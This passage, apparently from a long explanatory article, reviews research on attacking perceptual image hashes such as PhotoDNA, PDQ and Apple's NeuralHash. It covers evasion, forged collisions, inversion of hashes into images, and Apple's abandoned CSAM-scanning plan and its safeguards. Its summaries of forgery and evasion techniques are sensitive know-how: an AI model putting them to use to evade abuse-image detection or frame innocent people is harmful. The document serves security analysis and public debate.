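PhotoDNA's algorithm was kept secret for most of its life, a protection that Apple gave up when it put NeuralHash on phones. *Squint Hard Enough*, a study by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, reports that Microsoft and NCMEC gave the software only to organisations that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft also offers PhotoDNA as a cloud service, whose terms restrict access to the algorithm, the list and the results of a scan. Neither organisation explained the secrecy, but they presumably feared that public analysis would help people evade the system.

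PhotoDNA's secrecy broke down around the time of the NeuralHash episode. In 2021 Neal Krawetz published what he said was a description of the algorithm, based on public documents. A compiled copy of the software also leaked. Prokos and colleagues say someone extracted it from a forensic program in 2020, while Athalye, in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, dates the leak to around August 2021, when the first NeuralHash collisions appeared. Both could be right if few people noticed the copy at first, as happened with Ygvar's.

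The leaked copy was less useful to an attacker than Ygvar's. It allowed black-box attacks, but the compiled code didn't show the mathematics in a usable form, so PhotoDNA's workings remained partly hidden until 2026.

### Evading hashes that use no learning

In June 2021, two months before Apple's announcement, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye published the first results from *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, showing that simpler hand-designed hashes were easy to evade. They tested aHash, dHash, two versions of pHash, and PDQ, but not PhotoDNA.

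Facebook released PDQ in 2019 and published its design. Like pHash, PDQ uses only the coarse patterns of light and dark in a small grey version of the picture. It measures the strength of 256 patterns and assigns a 1 to each that is stronger than the median and a 0 to the rest. Two PDQ hashes match if their Hamming distance is small enough. Facebook doesn't claim in its documentation that PDQ can resist attackers.

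Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker who could hash any picture but did not know how the algorithm worked. They put 100,000 ImageNet photos on a mock list and tried to alter 1,000 of them so they no longer matched their originals, then repeated the experiment nine times with new samples. They tested each hash at three matching thresholds, the loosest of which would probably flag too many innocent pictures to be practical. The attack failed on one photo, with aHash, and succeeded on all the others.

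The hashes differed in how much an attacker had to change a photo. At the loosest thresholds, an average alteration of 10% of the brightness range was enough for 95.3% of photos with dHash, 86.8% with aHash, 83.5% with the standard pHash and 73.4% with PDQ. Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, which seems overstated, and they acknowledge that PDQ needed the most visible ones. The white-box attack on NeuralHash needed far smaller changes, probably in large part because it had to flip only one bit. PDQ's loosest threshold still counted two hashes as a match when they differed in 90 of their 256 bits.

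The study also includes a piece of mathematics that has no counterpart for NeuralHash. Before pHash turns its measurements into bits, they are a linear function of the small picture, *y* = *Ax*, where *x* lists the brightness of the pixels. The rows of *A* are at right angles to one another and have length 1. If an attacker alters the picture by δ, the output moves by *A*δ, and

|*A*δ| ≤ |δ|.

To move the output a distance *T*, the attacker must therefore alter the small picture by at least *T*. A neural network can amplify a tiny change as it passes from layer to layer, but this part of pHash cannot. But this guarantee offers little protection in practice. The loosest threshold that Jain and colleagues tried on these unrounded measurements was 1.6, for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each pixel by 5% of the brightness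 range, and the researchers proved that the minimum change can be enough.

Loosening the threshold further would force attackers to make larger changes, but Jain and colleagues estimated that it would probably also mean flagging and decrypting more than a billion images a day. Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much, because an attacker could alter the image differently each time.

Their attacker could hash as many pictures as needed. A company that scans on its own server can limit this, but Hao and colleagues showed at the CCS security conference in 2021 that evasion was still possible with a limited number of attempts. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, summarises their work and adds that an alteration that defeats one perceptual hash is likely to defeat many others. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had found that forged collisions, by contrast, rarely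 worked on a hash with an unrelated design. Both findings can hold because an evader can change the hash in any way, and an alteration that changes one algorithm's hash will often change another's. A forger has to produce the target picture's exact hash, which is different for each algorithm.

### Forging PhotoDNA matches

In November 2021, Prokos and colleagues published the first forged matches for PhotoDNA. Using the leaked copy, they altered one picture until its hash was close to that of another. They needed the target picture's hash but not the picture itself, so a leaked list of hashes would have been enough. They could not calculate gradients directly, so they estimated them from the hashes of many slightly altered pictures.

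They tried 30 pairs of ImageNet photos on each algorithm. According to their conference slides, 17 of the 30 PhotoDNA attempts and all 30 PDQ attempts came close enough to count as a match under the baseline they had set. The paper nevertheless describes PDQ as somewhat more robust than PhotoDNA against this attack. The counts suggest the opposite, but each algorithm had its own baseline, and the counts don't measure how much the attack degraded the pictures. With only 30 pairs per algorithm, the attack's true success rate against PhotoDNA could be anywhere from about 40% to about 75%.

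All these forgeries were near-collisions. In one published PhotoDNA example, the hash's 144 numbers differ from the target's by an average of about 12, and in another by about 2.4. A closer match can degrade the image more. The team also altered pictures so that they looked the same to a person but their hashes no longer matched the originals'.

Madden and colleagues, whose 2024 study gave NeuralHash a fairly favourable report, also tested PhotoDNA and PDQ. They concluded that all three resist black-box attacks if the attacker can make only limited changes and a limited number of attempts. Those limits are no more realistic for leaked software than for NeuralHash. The study also could not address white-box attacks on PhotoDNA, because nobody had published the necessary mathematics.

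Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, describe a function they call Alleged PhotoDNA, which gave the same hashes as the leaked software for a large collection of test images. The two may still work differently inside, but an attacker only needs the outputs to match, and the researchers also tested their attacks on PhotoDNA itself.

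The function turned out to be piecewise linear and differentiable. In the toy row of pixels, for example, brightening the second pixel by 2 added 2 to both the rise and the fall, and brightening it by 4 would add 4 to both. The effect stays proportional until the change turns a rise into a fall or the reverse, and then a different linear rule applies. An attacker can therefore predict how changing any pixel will affect the hash. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed near-linear behaviour for the weakness of neural networks, and PhotoDNA has the same property although nobody trained it.

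Prokos and colleagues had described PhotoDNA as non-differentiable and expected this to make it harder to attack than NeuralHash. The later result is more convincing because it includes an explicit function and successful attacks that use it.

Deryck and colleagues could alter a picture so that its PhotoDNA hash exactly matched that of an unrelated picture. The altered pictures looked even better when the hashes only had to nearly match, which is all a PhotoDNA system requires. The researchers could also move a picture's hash far from the original with hardly any visible change. Their success rates were at or close to 100%, and the attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Earlier attacks had taken hours on several machines and produced only near-collisions.

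They also found weaknesses that don't require a search. The hash depends only on the sum of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, so two pictures with quite different colours can have the same hash. Pictures whose hash is all zeros are also trivial to find.

The researchers told Microsoft about their findings before publishing. In March 2026, the security news site CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the current version of PhotoDNA, and that the details remained private for safety reasons. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their talks with Microsoft as constructive and focused on fixing the problems, and say that PhotoDNA is continually updated.

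### Near-collisions among ordinary photos

PhotoDNA also produces false matches between unaltered photos. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the leaked PhotoDNA software on the same 202,599 celebrity portraits in which they found NeuralHash collisions.

| | False matches (pairs) | Hashes before the first | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NeuralHash, exact match** | 12 | about 70,000 (2<sup>16.1</sup>) | 64.7% |
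| **PhotoDNA, threshold 150** | 1 | about 131,000 (2<sup>17</sup>) | 24.1% |
| **PhotoDNA, threshold 175** | 32 | about 25,000 (2<sup>14.6</sup>) | 17.8% |

With the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA missed fewer copies and produced fewer false matches than NeuralHash. With the looser one, it missed even fewer copies but produced more false matches. The caveats about this collection apply here too. Pictures without people again produced no false matches.

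The closest false match had a distance of 144. Steinebach had found none below 200, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their result as contradicting his. The difference may only reflect how many pairs each study compared. Steinebach compared 2,000 photos with one another, or about 2 million pairs, and a sample of 600 photos with a collection of 160,000, or about 96 million pairs. The portraits make about 20.5 billion pairs. At a threshold of 175, about one pair in 640 million was a false match. At that rate, Steinebach's tests would have produced about 0.15 false matches on average. He warned that his tests were small compared with real use and that operators might need a stricter threshold.

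His figures for missed copies, however, were much lower than 24.1% or 17.8%. He made his copies by compressing and resizing photos, while the portrait study used near-duplicates already in the collection, including some that PhotoDNA was never meant to match.

### One in 50 billion

These error rates are hard to reconcile with the best-known claim about PhotoDNA, that it wrongly flags at most one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the claim and found that Farid gave the figure in written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in 2019, without explaining how anyone had arrived at it. The European Commission repeated it in 2023 as an estimate "based on testing".

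The same number appears as a design target in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The technology had to process an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of known images, and neither extract nor share identifiable content. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no independent test that has confirmed the one-in-50-billion figure. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC claim of an even lower rate, less than one in a trillion, and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

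Whether the portraits refute the claim depends on whether it means one false match in 50 billion images or in 50 billion comparisons. The portraits produced one false match in 20.5 billion pairs. If the true rate were one in 50 billion comparisons, a search of this size would still find a false match about a third of the time. But the 2008 requirement is about images, and a service compares each image with a whole list, so the rate per pair has to be multiplied by the list's length to get the rate per image.

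With 300,000 portraits on the list, about one portrait in 68,000 would match falsely at a threshold of 150, and about one in 2,100 at 175. To limit false matches to one image in 50 billion with a list that long, the rate per pair would have to be about one in 15 quadrillion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched far too few pairs to measure a rate that low, but they still found a false match.

They go too far in the other direction when they describe the gap themselves. They put the false-positive rate between one in a thousand and more than one in ten, but the higher figures, like their NeuralHash estimates, assume that up to 100 million portraits can all match one another.

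### What a hash reveals

The fourth requirement in the 2008 list, that the technology should not share identifiable content, has also come into question. Microsoft said that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible" and so nobody could use it to recreate an image. In support of this, a 2019 study by Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai, in collaboration with Microsoft, reported that PhotoDNA resisted attempts to classify pictures from their hashes.

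In December 2021, Athalye, who had written the NeuralHash collision program four months earlier, released a neural network called Ribosome that turns a PhotoDNA hash back into a small picture. Athalye trained it on pictures paired with hashes that the leaked software had generated. The results, which Athalye compares to thumbnails, are blurry and vary in quality, but in the better ones a viewer can make out a face or the outline of a body.

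Strictly speaking, Microsoft was right that nobody can reverse the hash, since many pictures share the same hash. Ribosome produces a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, from a hash of only 144 numbers. It has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training, including the colours, because PhotoDNA discards colour before calculating the hash. A version that Athalye trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces whatever the original showed.

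Steinebach therefore asked whether the rebuilt pictures depend more on the hashes or on the training data. Two results suggest that the hashes contribute a good deal. A version of Ribosome trained on a general collection of photos could still reproduce a face. Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes in a picture without a network trained on other photos, using the same optimisation methods as in their forgeries. This is unsurprising, since a PhotoDNA hash is roughly a coarse map of where the picture gets lighter and darker.

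Prokos and colleagues also tried sorting pictures by their hashes, in early experiments left out of the published paper. A simple network could tell dog pictures from internet memes 68% of the time using only the PhotoDNA hash, compared with 87% using the picture itself. It could tell charts from nature photos 92% of the time from the hash, but only 75% from the picture. A hash cannot contain more information than the picture it came from, so the second result mostly shows how rough the experiment was. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim.

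A NeuralHash reveals much less about an image than a PhotoDNA hash does. The classifier that Struppek and colleagues trained on NeuralHashes beat chance, but identified the subject correctly only 4.34% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the lengths of the hashes suggest why PhotoDNA reveals more. A NeuralHash has 96 bits, each recording only the sign of a number, while a PhotoDNA hash stores 144 measurements tied to particular parts of the picture.

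Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest that longer hashes might reduce false matches, but note that a longer hash also reveals more about the picture.

### How much of the weakness comes from learning?

The attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and the simpler hashes show that a hash can be vulnerable even without a neural network. All perceptual hashes change gradually as the picture changes, and a forger can use that gradual change as a guide. They also have to discard most of the picture, which leaves room to alter what a viewer sees without changing the hash, or to change the hash without visibly altering the picture. PhotoDNA, for example, shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 pixels, then reduces those 676 brightness values to 144 numbers.

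Being a neural network did make NeuralHash quicker to attack at first. Cornelius published a collision within hours of Ygvar's post because many researchers already had software for calculating a network's gradients. For PhotoDNA, near-collisions took months after the leaked copy became widely known, and exact ones took more than four years. That delay is a poor measure of PhotoDNA's strength, because someone first had to work out the formula from compiled code, and Athalye thought the secrecy had discouraged people from studying it at all. Once Deryck and colleagues had the formula, the attacks were about as fast and reliable as those on NeuralHash.

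The one advantage of hand-designed hashes is that people can analyse them. Jain and colleagues proved how much an attacker must change a picture to move the unrounded pHash a given distance, and nobody has a comparable proof for NeuralHash. So far, such proofs have mostly shown how little protection the designs offer. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider designing a perceptual hash that resists white-box attacks a much harder open problem than designing one that gives fewer accidental matches.

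PhotoDNA's better record with ordinary copies is probably due in large part to its matching rule, since NeuralHash also misses fewer copies when its hashes are allowed to differ slightly.

### What running on a server changes

Most companies that use PhotoDNA run it on their own servers, which already hold the pictures in readable form. Prokos and colleagues argue that this limits the harm from a forged match. An employee can look at the flagged picture and dismiss the match, and the customer loses no further privacy. In an end-to-end encrypted service, where only the sender and recipient can normally read a message, the company would see only the pictures whose hashes matched. A forged match would expose a private picture to the company even if the reviewer dismissed the match.

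Keeping the list on a server also hides it from attackers. If every phone held a list of PhotoDNA hashes, someone could extract it, forge images that match the hashes and try to reconstruct rough images of abuse victims. Apple's blinded table would have prevented this. An alternative that Microsoft calls Edge Hash computes PhotoDNA on the customer's device and sends the result to the company for comparison. The list stays secret, but the company receives a hash of every picture and might use it to reconstruct the outlines of pictures that match nothing.

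In the European debate over scanning private messages, the open letter *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026) cites the PhotoDNA research as evidence that perceptual hashes are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed it. Leblanc-Albarel is one of them and Preneel is the letter's Belgian press contact, so it is not independent support for their findings.

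Matching pictures on a server helps much less against evasion. Companies can hide whether a picture matched and limit how many pictures an account uploads. But since the leak, evaders have been able to measure on their own computers how far an alteration moves a picture's hash. The operator's threshold is still secret, though Jain and colleagues' attack on other hashes worked even at thresholds too loose for practical use.

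## Would forged collisions have got past the rest of Apple's system?

Apple had planned for forged collisions before anyone published one. On 13 August 2021, five days before Cornelius posted the beagle pair, Apple released a threat review that considered whether someone might alter harmless pictures to match hashes on the CSAM list. A second perceptual hash on Apple's servers was meant to reject those pictures, and human reviewers would look at any that got through.

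In *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor*, Schneier (2021) doubted that the second hash was part of Apple's original design, because the first specification did not mention it. Apple may have designed it in the eight days after the announcement, or may only have left it out of the earlier documents. Either way, it was not a response to the published collisions.

### From a listed hash to a victim's account

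An attacker who wants Apple to report an innocent customer needs a hash that is on Apple's list. One listed picture is enough to get it, since anyone can run the extracted NeuralHash on the picture. The Verge, as quoted by Tsai, wrongly took this to require access to NCMEC's database. The secrecy of the list is therefore a good barrier against researchers and pranksters, who cannot lawfully hold such pictures, but it does little to stop people who already trade them.

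If half of such an attacker's pictures were on the list but the attacker could not tell which, the attacker would need about 60 forgeries, each aimed at a different picture's hash, to get 30 matches on average. Apple's rule that two organisations must submit each hash would lower the share of pictures on the list and so raise the number of forgeries needed. An attacker who knew for certain that one hash was on the list might need no others, provided that Apple counted different photos with the same hash as separate matches. Sarah Jamie Lewis's worry about burst shots depends on the same assumption.

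Making the forgeries is the easiest part. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues measured, 33 starting photos would yield about 30 forgeries, though their program targeted the nearest of thousands of hashes.

The victim must then save the forgeries to a photo library that uploads to iCloud, and the victim's phone must compute the same hashes as the attacker's computer. This is a moderate barrier. A person would need some persuasion to keep dozens of pictures from someone else, but the attacker could skip this step if the victim used an app that saves incoming pictures automatically.

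Passing the threshold exposes less than some critics feared. One of them, quoted by Tsai, imagined police sending a suspect more than 30 colliding images, which would give Apple access to the suspect's data, and then demanding that data from Apple. But Apple could decrypt only the reduced copies of photos that matched, so the police would mostly get back the pictures they had sent. (Apple could already read the rest of the suspect's iCloud photos, with or without a forgery.)

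There are two exceptions. First, the threshold would no longer protect a private photo that had matched by chance. At the rate Apple measured, someone with 100,000 photos has about a 0.3% chance of having one. Second, a person with ten listed images would normally stay below the threshold, but would reach it if someone added twenty forgeries. The later checks should reject the forgeries and confirm the ten real matches. Apple did not say how many confirmed matches it would require at that stage.

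### When a second hash helps

The second hash works only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as NeuralHash. Rescorla wrote in Educated Guesswork that the two should be independent, so that two different images with the same NeuralHash would be unlikely to match on the second hash too. His example of a hash that isn't independent is one that runs NeuralHash's output through SHA-1, a cryptographic hash. The new codes look nothing like the old ones, but every pair of images that collides on NeuralHash also collides on the second hash.

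Let *q* be the share of forged NeuralHash matches that also match on the second hash. If each forgery has the same chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 30 gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>30</sup>,

and the attacker needs 30/*q* forged matches, on average, to get 30 through.

| Share that fool the second hash (*q*) | Chance that at least one of 30 gets through | Forged matches needed for 30 to get through |
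|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 30 million |
| 1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 96% | 300 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 60 |

The top row applies if the two hashes are fully independent and the second hash's ordinary error rate equals Apple's worst-case figure for NeuralHash. If even one forgery in ten also fooled the second hash, the check would be weak, particularly if a single confirmed match was enough to send an account to the reviewers.

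Rescorla did not know how the second hash worked. His "wild guess" was that it had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features. He suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the two overlapped, which it could have done without revealing the algorithm.

The nearest evidence favours Apple. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forgeries rarely carried over to a hash of unrelated design. Natural collisions might be harder for a second algorithm to catch. A forger's alterations exploit the details of one particular network, but the nail and the ski in ImageNet have similar outlines, which could confuse another algorithm too.

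### Forging against both hashes

An attacker who knew the second algorithm would not have to rely on luck. Educated Guesswork therefore argued that the second hash must be secret as well as independent.

A forgery that matches one hash can still fail a second, as the four-square toy example from the first section shows. The listed photo had brightness values of 200, 130, 60 and 50 and the code 1100. The forger gave an unrelated photo the same code by changing its values from 130, 110, 125 and 115 to 130, 126, 114 and 115. Suppose a second toy hash compares each square with the next and assigns a 1 when they differ by more than 20. The listed photo's second code is 110 and the forgery's is 000, so a check using the second hash rejects the forgery.

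A forger who knows both rules can use 155, 130, 105, 110 instead. This gives 1100 on the first hash and 110 on the second. The total alteration is larger, at 70 levels compared with 27.

Against real hashes, the forger would add together a loss for each one and follow the gradient of the sum:

L₁ + L₂ + λ · (1 − SSIM).

A second hash like PhotoDNA would add 144 fairly loose conditions to NeuralHash's 96. The total is still far smaller than the number of pixel values a forger can adjust, so a forger seems to have plenty of room to satisfy both hashes. But counting conditions doesn't show how often a joint attack would succeed or how bad the pictures would look. Both remain unclear because Athalye, like Struppek and colleagues, attacked only NeuralHash, and no outsider could test Apple's second hash.

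The second hash would run on the visual derivative, not the original photo, so the attacker's changes would also have to survive the conversion, which Apple never fully described. Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels and may blur away part of a fine alteration.

Keeping the second hash secret was more realistic than hiding NeuralHash, because the second hash would run on servers. If it leaked, Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. But Apple did not have the CSAM, so it could not compute the second hashes from the originals. Rescorla pointed out that the child-safety organisations would have to run the second hash themselves or send Apple reduced copies of the images to hash. If they ran it themselves, several organisations would hold the secret software, and it could leak as PhotoDNA did. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*,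 warned against a system that relied for its resilience on keeping the list and the server's model secret.

### The CLIP test

Roboflow also tried out a different kind of second check when it ran Cornelius's two pictures through CLIP. Dwyer scored each picture against the 10,000 most common English words. For the beagle photo, the closest word was "lycos", with a similarity of 0.251, just ahead of "dog" at 0.248. For the grey image, the closest word was "generated", at 0.287. Dwyer concluded that Apple could use a similar network to screen out forgeries before they reached a reviewer.

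The test shows that a NeuralHash collision does not always carry over to another network. But it covers only one pair, and an easy one, since the grey image hardly looks like a photograph. More importantly, Cornelius had not tried to fool CLIP. Dwyer expected an image that fooled both networks to be much harder to make, but did not try to make one. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights, so a forger could have calculated its gradients too.

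Dwyer also suggested using the second network to check whether a picture was CSAM before the picture was flagged to leave the phone. Running this check on the phone would give attackers the second network as well as the first. It would also change what the system does, because the second network would have to classify new pictures instead of recognising copies of known ones.

### What a reviewer would see

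Human review is the strongest barrier to a false report because the forged picture must look harmless to the victim, who would otherwise delete it, but look like CSAM to the reviewer. An altered photo of a cat cannot do both as long as the reduced copy the reviewer sees resembles the original.

The reviewers did not have the listed images, so they could not compare a customer's photo with the one it had supposedly matched. In Apple's words, they were "confirming one thing only", namely that the visual derivatives were CSAM. The hard cases would be legal sexual pictures of adults whose age is difficult to judge from a low-resolution copy. A forger who started from such pictures would be more likely to get past the reviewers, and the second hash would then matter much more. NCMEC, which has the originals, could still discover the mistake after Apple had disabled the account.

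Rescorla thought human review would probably do "a pretty good job" of preventing false reports to the police, unless there was a huge amount to review.

### Other things an attacker might want

Some attackers would not need to get anyone reported, so they would face fewer barriers.

| Aim | Needs a listed hash | Needs a victim's phone | Must fool the second hash | Must fool the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
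| **Get an innocent person reported** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Flood the reviewers** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Discredit the system** | no | no | no | no |

Someone who wanted to flood the reviewers could upload forgeries to their own accounts. Suppose 30 pictures from each of 10,000 such accounts got past the second hash. At five seconds a picture, one person would need about 52 eight-hour days to check all 300,000. A large company could handle that, and a reviewer could probably dismiss most accounts after a few pictures. The attack would have to be much larger, or last a long time, to overwhelm the reviewers.

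In Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech*, the Motherboard report on the first collision, Nicholas Weaver said that attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team" until it built a filter for the forged images. This is plausible if the forgeries share a feature that a filter can recognise. His claim is weaker if attackers can adapt to the filter, though they would have little information to work with, because Apple did not plan to tell customers when it had rejected a match.

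A pair of pictures was enough to discredit the system. A website called thishashcollisionisnotporn.com, which Tsai recorded in September 2021, displayed photos of kittens altered to share the beagle's hash. It warned that someone could do the same with the hash of known CSAM and send the kittens to a person they wanted to get into trouble. None of the kittens on the site would have counted towards Apple's threshold, and the warning didn't mention Apple's later checks. But visitors could see two obviously different animals that Apple's algorithm treated as the same picture, which is easier to grasp than an argument about independent errors.

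### Putting the wrong pictures on the list

An attacker could also tamper with the list of hashes rather than customers' photos. Apple's threat review assumed that a child-safety organisation might supply hashes of pictures that were not CSAM, by mistake or under coercion. Apple's first safeguard was to use only hashes supplied independently by at least two such organisations under different governments.

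The rule would stop most simple errors and any government acting alone. Educated Guesswork objected that two governments could agree to list each other's pictures, perhaps through an existing arrangement such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It also asked which organisation outside the United States Apple planned to use. Dwyer called the process opaque and "ripe for abuse".

The kind of database forgery that *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes could get round the rule without collusion. If someone altered a real abuse image so that it had the same hash as a widely shared protest photo, two organisations could each collect the image and properly list it. The protest photo would then match on every phone that uploaded it. But each photo would add only one match, so the attacker would need to do this for many photos. The second hash should also differ between the protest photo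 and the abuse image.

Apple also offered to let outsiders audit the list. It would publish a root hash for each version, which is a single code that changes if any entry changes. Customers could compare this code with the one shown on their phones. An auditor could confirm on Apple's premises that the list contained only hashes that the organisations had in common. The organisations would not need to reveal the hashes or the pictures.

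Rescorla accepted the general reasoning but found gaps. The audit would prove that two organisations had submitted a hash, but not that the picture it came from was CSAM. Customers would also have to trust the phone to report its root hash accurately. And giving everyone the same list would not guarantee the same treatment everywhere, because Apple could include entries for many countries and sort the matches on its servers. For example, it could use the second hash, intended as a safeguard against forgeries, to check each country's matches against a different database and so choose whom to flag.

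In response to the general concern, Apple said, in effect, that tampering with the list would not be enough. Someone would also have to tell Apple's reviewers which harmless pictures to flag and force them to do it, and Apple promised to refuse any such request. The last safeguard against a government was therefore Apple's own conduct, which tests of the hash cannot measure.

### Where the experts disagreed

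The experts who commented in August 2021 agreed on more of the technical facts than their headlines suggest. Rescorla said the collision meant "not much". He thought both forgery and evasion had been predictable, and was surprised only that a version of NeuralHash was already on people's devices. Apple told reporters that it had built the system with collisions in mind. Matthew Green called the collision valid as a proof of concept. These statements are compatible because Green was talking about the hash function, while Rescorla and Apple were talking about the whole system.

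On 28 August, NPR (2021) interviewed Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist, about a similar system he had built with Anunay Kulshrestha. Mayer said they had solved the hard technical problem of matching known CSAM. According to Rescorla, Mayer made several of the same points about the collision as Rescorla himself. But Mayer and Kulshrestha had concluded that the technology was dangerous even when it worked, since a service "could simply swap in any content-matching database" without users knowing. They rejected the suggestion that critics had misunderstood Apple, saying "The problem is, we understand exactly how it works."

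Schneier's complaint that Apple had neglected the adversarial context is unfair about forgery, because Apple had already described the attack and two defences against it. The complaint is fairer about evasion, for which Rescorla could find no clear countermeasure, and about the list, where Apple's safeguards depended heavily on its own promises.

Struppek and colleagues later supplied the measurements that this debate lacked, but only for NeuralHash. Nobody has comparable figures for the second hash or the reviewers. The chance of an innocent person being reported was probably very small, mainly because of the reviewers. How likely forgeries were to reach those reviewers depended on the second hash, which Apple kept secret.

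### Proposed repairs

Engineers often strengthen a neural network through adversarial training, in which they add attackers' altered pictures to the training set and teach the network to handle them correctly. For NeuralHash, this would probably help more against forgery than evasion. A forger has to change dozens of bits of a picture's hash, so if the network responded less to small alterations, the forger would have to make more visible ones. Evasion would be harder to prevent because it takes only one changed bit, so the network's output would have to stay almost exactly the same for every altered copy.

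Keeping the whole model on a server would deny attackers its gradients. Rescorla argues in Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* that this secrecy makes perceptual hashes a sensible choice for conventional systems. Apple, however, would have had to give up the main point of its plan and its promise that researchers could check the code. Secrecy also would not have prevented natural collisions, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found without using the hashes' inner workings.

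Bhatia and Meng tested their own repair, an extra cryptographic hash (SHA-256) at the end, and it removed the gradual shift between two blended photos' codes. The attack that guessed a photo's category from its hash fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten categories, and near-collisions became much harder to find. But if N(x) is the NeuralHash of picture x, then

N(x) = N(x′) implies SHA(N(x)) = SHA(N(x′)).

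Bhatia and Meng give this as an advantage because matching copies still match, but it also means that every exact forgery still works. An attacker with the network can ignore the extra step and match the 96 bits that go into it. If a list of the final codes leaked, the repair would stop a forger from working back from them to the NeuralHashes, but someone who had a listed picture could still compute its NeuralHash directly. The repair does hinder near-collisions, but these were already useless against Apple's exact matching.

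Rescorla considered replacing the perceptual hash with a cryptographic one, which would nearly eliminate forgery but make evasion trivial. A perceptual hash adds little if nearly all the images in circulation are exact copies. He suggested measuring what fraction of the pictures flagged by PhotoDNA are bit-for-bit identical to the original, but knew of no public data.

He thought this change would make Apple's second hash and visual inspection unnecessary. He was right about forged pictures but not about a corrupted list. A harmless photo that two organisations had wrongly listed would still match under a cryptographic hash, and only a person looking at it would notice the mistake.

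### Could a neural network resist collisions?

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that certain networks can resist collisions. If finding any collision is infeasible, so is forging a picture to match a given one, which is at least as hard.

They study a perceptron, a network with a single layer. It multiplies an input *x*, a list of *N* numbers that are each −1 or 1, by a matrix *A* of random numbers. This gives *P* results, and the network converts each into one output bit. NeuralHash ends in much the same way, with a matrix and a step that keeps only the signs. But Benedetti and colleagues replace the sign step with a square wave,

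φ(*h*) = sgn(*h*/2δ mod 1),

where "mod 1" subtracts the nearest whole number. With δ = 0.5, a result of 0.3 gives a positive output, 0.7 a negative one and 1.2 a positive one again. The output switches every time *h* moves by δ, whereas NeuralHash's bits switch only at zero.

For suitable settings, many collisions exist, but they have an overlap gap, meaning that sets of collisions at certain intermediate distances from one another do not occur. This rules out a broad class of search methods, those whose answer changes only slightly when the problem does. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method works in this range. In one experiment, with δ = 0.6, a strong search algorithm stopped finding collisions when the output was longer than about 15% of the input, well below the roughly 90% at which they predict a gap.

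This is an unproven conjecture about very large random networks, and the setting is far from image matching. The network's inputs are what machine-learning researchers would normally call the weights, the matrix stands in for the data, and nobody trains the network to recognise anything. The difficulty also depends on allowing each input only two values. If the inputs could take any value and the output was shorter than the input, linear algebra would find a nonzero change *v* with *Av* = 0, which leaves every output bit unchanged. A pixel has 256 possible values in each colour, so a forger has much more freedom than two-valued inputs allow.

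The greatest difference is in how the network handles similar inputs. Benedetti and colleagues found that collisions between nearly identical inputs could remain easy to find, so they put an error-correcting code in front of the network to turn small differences between inputs into large ones. A perceptual hash has to give similar inputs the same or similar values, because a photo and its compressed copy are supposed to match.

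## Why did Apple drop the plan, and where does image matching stand now?

Apple delayed the photo check on 3 September 2021, four weeks after announcing it, and cancelled it in December 2022 without running it on customers' accounts. When Apple explained the decision in 2023, it wrote about surveillance and data security and did not mention NeuralHash or collisions.

### Delay and cancellation

On 19 August 2021, the day after Cornelius posted the first collision, senior Apple staff met the digital-rights group Access Now. According to Access Now (2021), they confirmed that the child-safety features would not be in the first release of iOS 15, due within weeks. Apple was probably keeping to its schedule rather than retreating, since it had promised the features only for later that year.

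Fortune (2021) reported that Apple also said it would bring in an independent auditor, but the outcry continued. On 3 September, Apple announced that it would take more time over the coming months to collect input and make improvements. It cited "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" and did not name a specific flaw.

Apple had delayed all the features, but in December 2021 it released the warnings about explicit pictures in children's Messages accounts under the name Communication Safety. On 7 December 2022, Apple told Wired that it would not go ahead with the CSAM detection tool. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data", it said in the statement, which Gizmodo reprinted.

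Apple announced new iCloud security features on the same day, including fully encrypted backups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had campaigned against the photo check, had long demanded such backups. In 2021, Rescorla had guessed that Apple wanted the photo check in place before it encrypted iCloud photos so that only their owners could read them. Apple did extend its encryption, but it dropped the check that was supposed to make this acceptable to child-safety groups. Apple also gave up the conventional alternative, scanning files on its servers, for any customer who used the new encryption, because it can't scan files it can't read.

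### Apple's explanation

Apple gave no reason in its December statement for shelving the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). It explained the decision after Sarah Gardner, who ran the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, emailed Apple's chief executive on 30 August 2023. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove CSAM in iCloud and to give users a way to report it, and warned that the campaign would go public in a week.

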